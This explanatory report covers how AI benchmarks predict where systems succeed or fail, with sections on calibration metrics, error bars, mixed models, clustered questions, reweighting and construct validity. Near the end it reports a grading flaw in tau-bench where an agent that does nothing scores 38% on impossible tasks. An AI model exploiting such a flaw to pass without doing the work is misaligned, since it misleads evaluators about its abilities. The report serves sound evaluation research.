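# Predictability in AI evaluation: benchmarks that reliably indicate where systems succeed or fail

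## What it means for a benchmark to predict success and failure

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence (AI), made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models and track progress, and companies quote the scores when they release a product. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits the image-classification benchmark ImageNet with setting off the rise of deep learning in 2012. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act also refers to benchmarks in its rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

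A benchmark's published score is usually an average, such as the share of questions a model answered correctly. People who rely on the score mostly want to know how the model will do on work that was not in the test. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) states that anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting that it will perform acceptably on future cases.

An average score can be a poor basis for predicting where a system will fail. For example, an accounting office might test two invoice-reading systems on the same 100 invoices, 20 of them handwritten, and find that each reads 80 correctly. System A reads every printed invoice correctly and every handwritten one incorrectly. System B's 20 errors fall at random, so the office can't tell from an invoice whether System B will misread it. With System A, the office can pass the handwritten invoices to a clerk, and the system makes no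 errors on the rest. With System B, passing 20 invoices to the clerk catches about four errors and leaves about 16 among the other 80. The office must then check every invoice or accept that about one in five of the unchecked ones is wrong.

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast in *PredictaBoard*, using two driving systems. The first always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, so a human can take over after dark. The second fails at random, so its driver never knows when to step in. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge the first system safer, even though the second does better on average.

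In this report, a *system* is the AI model or agent being tested, including its tools and instructions. An agent is a model that carries out a job over many steps. An *instance* is one question, prompt or job that the system is given and scored on. A *task* is a set of instances of the same kind, such as reading invoices or fixing software bugs. A *benchmark* may cover one task or dozens.

### Three levels of prediction

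The most modest prediction is a system's average score on the same benchmark. If the office draws another 100 invoices from the same pile, it can expect either system to read about 80 correctly, give or take sampling error, which is the chance variation from testing on a limited number of instances.

Predicting the average on a different task is harder. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested such predictions on a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, using the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. Four of the twelve were economic benchmarks, which stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the mean of the other eleven. The mean accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, with a typical error of 0.47 standard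 deviations.

That is a strong result for so crude a predictor, though release timing and scale alone accounted for 46%. Scores on one benchmark may predict scores on another largely because newer models do better at nearly everything. The eleven predicting benchmarks also included the other three economic ones, which made prediction easier. The target was itself a benchmark score, and nobody checked the predictions against real work.

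Neither kind of average shows which instances a system will fail on. That requires predicting the outcome on each instance. Instance-level predictions can also be averaged to predict overall accuracy. For example, an office whose mail is half handwritten can work out that System A will read 50% of it correctly, rather than the published 80%. Instance-level predictions can't be recovered from an average, since 80% fits System A and System B equally well.

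### Construct, external and predictive validity

Psychologists faced these problems long ago when testing people, and AI researchers have adopted much of their vocabulary. *Predictive validity* is how well results on a test forecast results on something outside the test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who has workers manipulate blocks. The employer has no interest in the blocks themselves, but the test is useful if its scores correlate with a later measure of something the employer does care about.

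*Construct validity* is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. The model was detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, rather than the condition itself. Most of the positive training images contained drains, and performance dropped by over 20% when those images were removed from the training data.

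*External validity* is whether a result holds in other settings. For example, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, ask whether a system that excels at International Mathematical Olympiad problems will also solve textbook linear algebra problems, which have a different format. The psychologist Samuel Messick, in a list reproduced in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), instead applies "external" to the prediction of outside criteria, which this report calls predictive validity.

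On this view, validity belongs to a claim based on a test, so the same score can support one claim but not another. Good olympiad results are reasonable evidence that a system can do textbook algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning also draws on common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems hardly test.

Researchers disagree about whether prediction needs construct validity at all. Salaudeen and colleagues, following the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, allow that if olympiad scores reliably predict algebra scores, they are valid for that use even when nobody can define the "mathematical reasoning" behind them. Cronbach and Meehl accept this for a known criterion, but point out that a counsellor usually has to forecast behaviour in new situations, where no one has measured the correlation. The forecast must then rest on some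 idea of what the test measures. The X-ray model's score, for example, would hold up on further patients who already had drains, but doctors have already found the condition in those patients, and untreated patients have no drain for the model to detect.

Researchers test for this weakness by separating *in-distribution* instances, which come from the same source as those used to build a predictor, from *out-of-distribution* instances, which come from a new task or benchmark. Pacchiardi and colleagues built predictors of language models' success from part of MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They tested the predictors on other MMLU-Pro questions and on the 5,761 instances of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly reasoning tasks. The predictions were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially in calibration.

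### How to score a prediction

A predictor gives each instance *i* a probability *aᵢ* that the system will succeed, and the outcome *vᵢ* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The predictor may be a person, the system itself, or a separate model called an assessor. Suppose a system attempts ten instances and succeeds on eight. The predictor gave six of the ten a probability of 0.9, and the system succeeded on all six. The predictor gave the other four a probability of 0.5, and the system succeeded on two.

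*Discrimination* is the ability to tell successes from failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of successes that a probability threshold picks out against the share of failures it lets through, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simpler reading, which Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, also give: it is the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. With ties counting half,

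AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (successes × failures)

Eight successes and two failures make 16 pairs of one success and one failure. The six successes at 0.9 rank above both failures, which gives 12 correctly ordered pairs. The two successes at 0.5 tie with both failures, which gives four pairs that count as half each. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 2) ÷ 16 = 0.875. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

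*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases rated 80%, 80% should succeed. To compute the expected calibration error, or ECE, one sorts the predictions into groups of similar probability. For each group *k*, one takes the gap between the mean stated probability *pₖ* and the share of successes *fₖ*, and weights it by the group's size *nₖ* out of *n*:

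ECE = Σₖ (nₖ ÷ n) × |pₖ − fₖ|

In the group at 0.9, the share of successes was 1, a gap of 0.1. The group at 0.5 had no gap. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. This figure depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Petersen and colleagues also warn that sample size strongly biases standard estimates, so comparing calibration between test sets of different sizes is risky.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

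Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ (aᵢ − vᵢ)²

The six jobs at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the four at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each, so the score is 1.06 ÷ 10 = 0.106. A perfect score is 0. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a predictor gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

A predictor could instead assign every job the average success rate, 0.8. All its predictions then fall into one group, where the predicted probability and the share of successes are both 0.8, so its calibration error is zero. But because every job gets the same probability, the predictions can't help anyone decide which job to check. All 16 pairs of a success and a failure are ties, each tie counts as half, and the AUROC is 0.5.

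A predictor can also separate successes from failures perfectly while giving probabilities far from the observed frequencies. Petersen and colleagues describe one that gives every success a probability slightly above one half and every failure a probability slightly below.

| Predictions for ten jobs, eight of which succeed | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for six jobs, 0.5 for four | 0.875 | 0.06 | 0.106 |
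| 0.8 for every job | 0.5 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.51 for each success, 0.49 for each failure | 1 | 0.49 | 0.240 |

The Brier score reflects both qualities. When all predictions in a group share one probability, it splits exactly into three terms, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out, with *q* for the overall success rate:

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ ÷ n)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ ÷ n)(fₖ − q)² + q(1 − q)

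The first term measures miscalibration with the same gaps as the ECE, but squared. The middle term improves the score when the predictor sorts jobs into groups with different success rates. The last term, q(1 − q), depends only on the system's average success rate. For the predictor in the table's top row, the sum is 0.006 − 0.060 + 0.160 = 0.106. For the constant predictor, the first two terms are zero, so the sum is 0.160.

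That remainder makes Brier scores hard to compare between systems. Always predicting a system's average success rate scores 0.25 if the system succeeds half the time and under 0.05 if it succeeds 95% of the time, though neither prediction helps identify which tasks the system will fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also report a rescaled version, in which predicting the system's average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

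Judging a method by calibration error alone can favor one that makes predictions worse. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for adjusting the probabilities that image classifiers attach to their answers. Its proponents had ranked it best among the methods they compared, based on calibration error. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the method cut the miscalibration term to less than a tenth of its former value, averaged over seven classifiers. But accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the Brier score more than doubled. The method had improved calibration by discarding most of the information that distinguished one category from another.

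### The argument for predictable AI

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2023) gave a name to the research programme that treats such predictions as a goal in their own right. It defines AI predictability as the extent to which one can anticipate key "validity indicators" of present and future AI. Validity here means the quality of an outcome, such as whether an answer is correct or safe, rather than the validity of a test.

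They make the definition quantitative by measuring *un*predictability. In the simplest case, with one system answering independent requests, it is the lowest expected loss that any predictor from a chosen family can reach:

unpredictability = min over predictors *a* in the family of E[S(a, v)]

S is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and the family of predictors has limited data, computing power or features. For System A, a predictor whose features include whether an invoice is handwritten can reach a loss of 0. For System B, the best available prediction is 0.8 for every invoice, which gives a loss of 0.16.

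How predictable a system's failures appear depends on the family of predictors considered. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One car's failures can be predicted well with a simple function of how winding the road is, and another's with a simple function of fog. Predicting the failures of two more requires both features. For the remaining two, no simple function of winding and fog works. Failures that look random may therefore follow a pattern that nobody has found yet.

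The same paper gives a real example, in which agents competed on navigation tasks in a simulated environment. Forecasting success every time gave a Brier score of 0.453, and forecasting the overall success rate gave 0.248. Using each agent's own average lowered the score to 0.176, and combining the agent's identity with three task features, including the reward's size and distance, lowered it to 0.154. Most of the improvement over the overall rate came from knowing which agent was playing, with a smaller part coming from the task features.

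Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability should take priority over performance. Nobody can verify a general-purpose system on every input, and users cannot tell from an average score when to rely on it. It is more practical to find the conditions under which the system will predictably work and use it only there, so that even an unreliable system can be useful. They add that liability law depends on whether someone could have foreseen a harm, and that human overseers need some idea of when to intervene. Later papers make the main claim only for risky uses (*100 instances is all you need*, 2024) or high-stakes applications (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025).

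Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a system which always fails is perfectly predictable, so they propose weighing predictability against performance. One way to do this is to measure a system's accuracy on the cases that remain after a predictor has rejected the doubtful ones.

The narrower claim also follows from a simple cost comparison. Suppose the accounting office can replace System A with System C, which reads 90% of invoices correctly and fails at random, and that a clerk who makes no mistakes costs €2 per invoice. For every 100 invoices, using System A and having the clerk process the 20 handwritten ones costs €40 and leaves no errors. System C leaves ten errors, or costs €200 if the clerk checks everything. System A is therefore cheaper if an error costs more than €4, despite its lower average accuracy, while below €4 it is cheaper to use System C without the clerk.

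## From a fixed set of questions to the questions not asked

The cost comparison between System A and System C treated their accuracy figures as exact. An office that has tested a system on 100 invoices has only an estimate of its accuracy, and the likely error in that estimate depends on which kind of accuracy the office wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. *Benchmark accuracy* is a system's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark could have included. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

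The share of correct answers can be used to estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, but the margins of error differ. An office that wants to know whether an update changed a system's results on its standard 100 test invoices needs only benchmark accuracy. To forecast results on next month's invoices, the office needs at least generalized accuracy.

### Variation between questions and between runs

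A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a question on one run and fail it on the next. Let xᵢ be the chance that the model solves question i. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance in scores into two parts. The within-question part is the variance between repeated runs on the same question. For question i, it equals xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails. The between-question part is the variance of xᵢ across questions.

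Suppose an evaluator runs each of n questions R times and averages the results. Averaging over R runs divides the within-question variance by R, and averaging over n questions divides it by n again. Let W be the mean of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) over all the questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the quantity it estimates, is then

SE for the fixed set = √(W ÷ (n × R))

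For the wider population, the evaluator must also allow for luck in which questions ended up in the benchmark. Miller treats them as independent random draws from a large, unseen "super-population". Each question's average now varies for two reasons, and the two variances add up. With B for the variance of xᵢ between questions,

SE for the population = √((B + W ÷ R) ÷ n)

For example, a system might answer 100 questions ten times each. If it always solves half of them and solves each of the others 40% of the time, its expected score is 70%. W is half of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.12. Every xᵢ lies 0.3 above or below the mean, so B is 0.09. The standard error is √(0.12 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points, for the fixed set, and √(0.102 ÷ 100), or about 3.2 points, for the population. The usual 95% intervals extend about two standard errors either side of 70%, from 68% to 72% for the fixed set and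 from 64% to 76% for similar questions.

| Design, with the same mix of questions | SE for the fixed set | SE for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 run each | 3.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 questions, 10 runs each | 1.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 questions, unlimited runs | 0 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 questions, 1 run each | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |

Extra runs can remove the error for the fixed set entirely, but with 100 questions the error for the population never falls below 3.0 points. An evaluator who can collect 1,000 answers and cares about new questions should therefore use 1,000 different questions. Treating ten runs on each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent results would give a standard error of 1.4 points, less than half the correct figure for the population.

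In practice nobody knows xᵢ. The evaluator can estimate the population error by dividing the standard deviation of the question averages by √n, even with one run per question. Estimating the fixed-set error requires repeated runs, because a single run can't show whether the system would answer differently the next time.

Some evaluators try to avoid within-question variation by setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Miller advises against this. A system that gets a true-or-false question right 40% of the time would always get it wrong at temperature zero, because the wrong answer is more likely. If the harder half of the example consisted of such questions, the score would fall from 70% to 50%, and the between-question variance would rise from 0.09 to 0.25.

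The split also helps show whether failures follow a pattern. System A, which reads every printed invoice and no handwritten one, has only between-question variance. If System B's errors change from run to run, all its variance is within-question. A single run on 100 invoices gives both systems the same score and standard error, but repeated runs tell them apart. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the variance on each task shows whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks or fails different ones each time.

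### What a mixed model adds

The formulas above work directly from averages. Keller and colleagues compare that approach with a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), which models the probability behind each answer. A simple version works as follows:

1. Treat each answer as the toss of a weighted coin, with a chance of success p that depends on the system and the question.
2. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A 50% chance becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 95% becomes 3. Log-odds can take any value, so adding terms together never produces a probability below 0 or above 1.
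3. Write the log-odds as the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, a form that item response models from educational testing share.
4. Assume that the difficulties follow a bell curve, and estimate its spread from the data along with the abilities.
5. Average the predicted probability over the whole curve to get generalized accuracy.

The last step matters because a system's chance of solving a question of average difficulty can differ from its accuracy across all questions. Suppose its log-odds of solving a question of average difficulty are 1, which is a 73% chance. If half of all questions are two units easier and half are two units harder, the system solves 95% of the easier ones and 27% of the harder ones, or 61% overall.

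The statistical model is "mixed" because it contains both random and fixed effects. Question difficulty is a *random effect*, meaning that the questions in the benchmark represent others like them. A *fixed effect* describes only the cases in the data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats both questions and prompt wordings as random, so its conclusions extend to other questions and wordings. It treats the choice of AI model as fixed, since evaluators usually pick models deliberately and don't want to generalize to others.

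Keller and colleagues applied GLMMs to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual exam-style questions). NIST's summary of the report compares the GLMM's intervals on GPQA-Diamond with those from the usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. The usual method's intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide for benchmark accuracy, because the method includes the between-question variance. Repeated runs narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, and the GLMM narrowed them further while giving similar accuracy estimates.

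Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose a second system in the worked example scores 75% with the same standard errors as the first. For the fixed set, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the five-point gap is significant. For the population of questions, it is 4.5 points if the two scores are treated as independent, and the gap is not significant. Miller recommends comparing the systems question by question instead, which removes some of the variation due to the choice of questions. If the two systems' results have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the standard error falls to 3.2 points, but the gap is still not significant.

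The GLMM's extra precision depends on its assumptions. The worked example would violate the assumption in the fourth step, because its questions fall into two clumps rather than along a bell curve, and a question that the system always solves has infinite log-odds. NIST says that a GLMM allows some checks of such assumptions, and that these checks can expose problems in a benchmark's design.

The model also estimates the difficulty of every question. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 language models than physics or biology questions. Questions that their writers had labelled as hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level all had about the same median estimated difficulty. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

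NIST also used the statistical model to separate variance between runs from variance between questions on BIG-Bench Hard. A set of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are logically valid). On the penguin task, the models were more consistent from run to run on each question, but their success varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore add more precision to the Formal Fallacies score, while the precision of the penguin score depends more on having enough questions.

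With agents, the software around the model is a further source of variation. This *scaffold* gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted mixed models to results from 22 agent benchmarks, adding terms for the scaffold and for combinations such as a model that does unusually well with one scaffold. They then estimated how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

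reliability = M ÷ (M + T ÷ t + S ÷ s + E ÷ (t × s))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, S is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E is the remainder. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every term except M and S ÷ s. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, and Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. A buyer who runs the same model in a different scaffold therefore can't count on the published ranking.

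### Related questions count for less

The formulas so far assume that each question is an independent draw. Invoices from one supplier share a layout, so a system that misreads one will probably misread the others, and 100 invoices from ten suppliers carry less information than 100 from different suppliers. Statisticians call such groups *clusters*. With m questions per cluster, the variance of the score grows by a factor known as the design effect:

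design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. It is 0 if results from the same cluster are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if all the questions in a cluster have the same result. With ten questions per cluster and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 100 questions give about as much information as 18 independent ones.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate this effect from the test results. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, the method multiplies the two scores' deviations from the mean. If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and increase the estimated variance. In Miller's results for models from the AI company Anthropic, the correction roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34. DROP asks 9,622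 questions about 588 passages of text. The correction nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect by drawing many small tests from a large pool. The pool came from GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school maths problems from templates, and a small open model answered the questions. When each test had 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of scores across tests was 2.65 points. When the 100 problems were ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.24 points. For the ten-template tests, 95% intervals calculated without accounting for the templates contained the score for the whole pool only 51% of the time.

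The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories rather than at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, making them about as informative as 26 random tasks. Clustering corrections that rely on the test's own results also fail when there are very few clusters. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the results could not show how repositories differ, and the corrected intervals never contained the full-benchmark score. Qiu instead estimated ρ from ten other systems' public results and widened the intervals accordingly, after which they contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time.

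The usual interval is also unreliable for small benchmarks, because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation with few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time in simulations with 100 independent questions. If a system answers all 20 questions of a test correctly, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead. For a score of 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

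### When actual use has a different mix

Even a correct standard error for generalized accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. Benchmark designers rarely draw questions at random from actual use, and Hardy and colleagues caution that a benchmark may not represent real-world work even if its results carry over to similar tasks.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmarks' harmful requests covered a narrow part of the range of possible prompts, at a measurable distance from the user queries. A clean result on such a benchmark gives no information about deployment unless one assumes a link between the test prompts and real ones. The comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of attack traffic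 exists.

If the benchmark and actual use differ only in their mix of cases, the evaluator can correct the score by sorting the questions into groups, or *strata*, measuring the success rate in each, and weighting the rates by each group's share of the actual work. Suppose System D solves 95% of easy instances and 40% of hard ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it scores 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 40 = 67.5%. In an office where nine jobs out of ten are easy, its expected success rate is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%. System E, which solves 85% of easy instances and 60% of hard ones, scores higher than D on the benchmark, at 72.5%, but has a lower expected success rate in the office, at 82.5%.

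| | Easy | Hard | Even mix | Nine easy to one hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System D | 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 89.5% |
| System E | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | 82.5% |

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows when such reversals are possible. It treats a benchmark score as a weighted average over difficulty, and measures the average distance the questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target mix. The benchmark can misstate the gap between two systems by at most that distance multiplied by the steepest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. If the true gap is larger than this maximum error, the ranking can't flip.

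Researchers estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks and compared each benchmark's distribution of difficulty with an even spread, their default when nobody knows the target mix. In ten of the 25, the average distance from the even spread was at least a tenth of the whole difficulty range. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark publishers also report scores weighted by usage in a few typical settings. For MMLU, an exam-style benchmark that reports overall accuracy across many subjects, this would mean weighting each subject by how often users ask about it.

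Reweighting assumes that the success rate within each stratum is the same in actual use as on the benchmark. If the office's easy jobs involve poorer scans than the benchmark's easy questions, and System D solves only 85% of them, its overall success rate is 80.5% instead of 89.5%. The standard error doesn't account for this drop, because it reflects only the benchmark's questions.

Qiu's SWE-bench experiment tested reweighting under favorable conditions. The samples came from the same 500 tasks whose overall score they were used to predict, so the success rates were unlikely to shift. Choosing repositories with equal probability, whatever their size, put the average score three to four points below the score on all 500 tasks. Reweighting by difficulty removed most of that bias and cut the standard deviation to about 5.5 points.

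The evaluator must also know the target mix and be able to sort new cases into strata before seeing the outcome. The GPQA-Diamond results suggest that question writers' labels may poorly predict which questions are hard for a language model. The estimate is also imprecise when a stratum is common in practice but rare in the benchmark. With one run on each of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, System D's reweighted score has a standard error of 2.9 points when nine jobs in ten are easy, but 6.2 points when nine in ten are hard.

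### What NIST's draft guidance asks evaluators to report

NIST has also drafted practical guidance for evaluators, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, but a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, already refers evaluators to the draft for agent evaluations. NIST's most recent evaluation draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers studies of how much AI improves what people can do.

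*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes a draft under which evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores. They should also document what they want to measure, how they will use the results, and whether the benchmark measures the goal directly or by proxy. The draft treats external validity, meaning relevance to real-world use, as a principle for designing the test procedure, and it warns against claims beyond a benchmark's intended scope. It also recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions, which a reader would need to reweight the score for a different mix of questions.

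The Princeton comment reports that the draft names the same two sources of variation as Miller: randomness in the model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of questions. The draft adds that the analysis may leave out other factors, such as prompt format or an agent's working conditions. An evaluator who used only one prompt format can therefore report a narrow interval for a score that would have been different with another format.

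## Whether questions and grading measure what the benchmark claims

A score can have a narrow margin of error and still be useless for prediction. Suppose an accounting office wants a system that finds the total on an invoice, and its grading program accepts any answer that contains the right amount. A system that copies out the entire invoice would score 100% on 1,000 invoices, with a 95% Wilson interval of 99.6% to 100%, but the office wouldn't know whether the system can find a total.

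*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that would rule this out. *Task validity* means that a system can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an answer if and only if the answer solves the task. The office's grader lacks outcome validity. The test would also lack task validity if the total were always the last number on the page, because a system could then find it without understanding invoices.

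### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how the designers of language model benchmarks deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

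One reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into categories. Two reviewers did this work separately for 46 randomly chosen papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 22% didn't define what the benchmark measured, and 48% of the definitions in the rest concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the questions came from datasets that were easy to obtain, a practice called convenience sampling, and another 27.0% used convenience sampling for some of their questions. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers reported uncertainty estimates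 or statistical tests, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The first five in the table bear most directly on prediction.

| Recommendation | Use for prediction |
|---|---|
| Choose representative questions | Results carry over best to questions like those in the sample |
| Measure only the intended ability | Failures caused by, say, a strict answer format may not recur in other settings |
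| Analyse the errors | The analysis can reveal which kinds of cases a system fails on |
| Prepare for contamination | Memorized answers don't help with new questions |
| Use statistical methods | The forecast gets a margin of error |
| Define what the benchmark measures | Readers can tell which new cases the score should apply to |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Readers learn which flaws the benchmark inherited |
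| Justify the benchmark's validity | Readers can check the link between the test and real use |

The American mathematics competition AIME illustrates the sampling problem. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a score on AIME would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

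SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software tasks in Qiu's sampling experiment, has a similar bias. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. About 87% are bug fixes, and annotators judged that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can fix small, clearly described bugs in popular Python projects, but weaker evidence that it can design new features or work in a company's private code.

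A buyer with unusual requirements may find no suitable benchmark. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help check 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks against the needs of government bodies. It looked for realistic public-sector tasks linked into whole processes, and for results on cost and fairness as well as success. No benchmark met all the criteria.

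Even a well-made question usually requires several abilities. GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, requires reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school maths, but less clearly a valid test of "logical reasoning". They suggest rating how much each problem depends on each skill.

### Correcting for guesses

Two in five of the reviewed benchmarks included multiple-choice questions, which a system can answer correctly by luck. Suppose a system knows a share *k* of the answers and picks blindly among *c* options on the rest. Its expected score *s* is

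s = k + (1 − k) ÷ c

Solving for *k* gives the standard correction for guessing:

k = (s − 1/c) ÷ (1 − 1/c)

With four options and a score of 70%, *k* is (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 60%. Out of 100 questions, the system can answer 60 without guessing and gets ten of the other 40 right by guessing. The correction matters for prediction because real tasks seldom include a list of options. If the office asked the same questions without options, it should expect about 60% of the answers to be correct, rather than 70%.

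The formula fails if the guesses aren't blind. A system that can always rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, so a score of 70% means it knows only 40% of the answers. Guesses also succeed more often if the options follow a pattern, such as correct answers tending to be longer. But if the wrong options match common misconceptions, a system may never guess right when it doesn't know the answer, and a score of 70% then means it knows 70% of the answers.

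The correction doesn't show which answers were guesses either. One way to find out is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders, because a system that knows the answer should keep choosing it.

### Grading errors in agent benchmarks

Agents can also pass tasks without the ability the tasks are meant to test. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how their designers reported results.

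In τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer service representative. 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. For these tasks, the grader checks that the booking database hasn't changed. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

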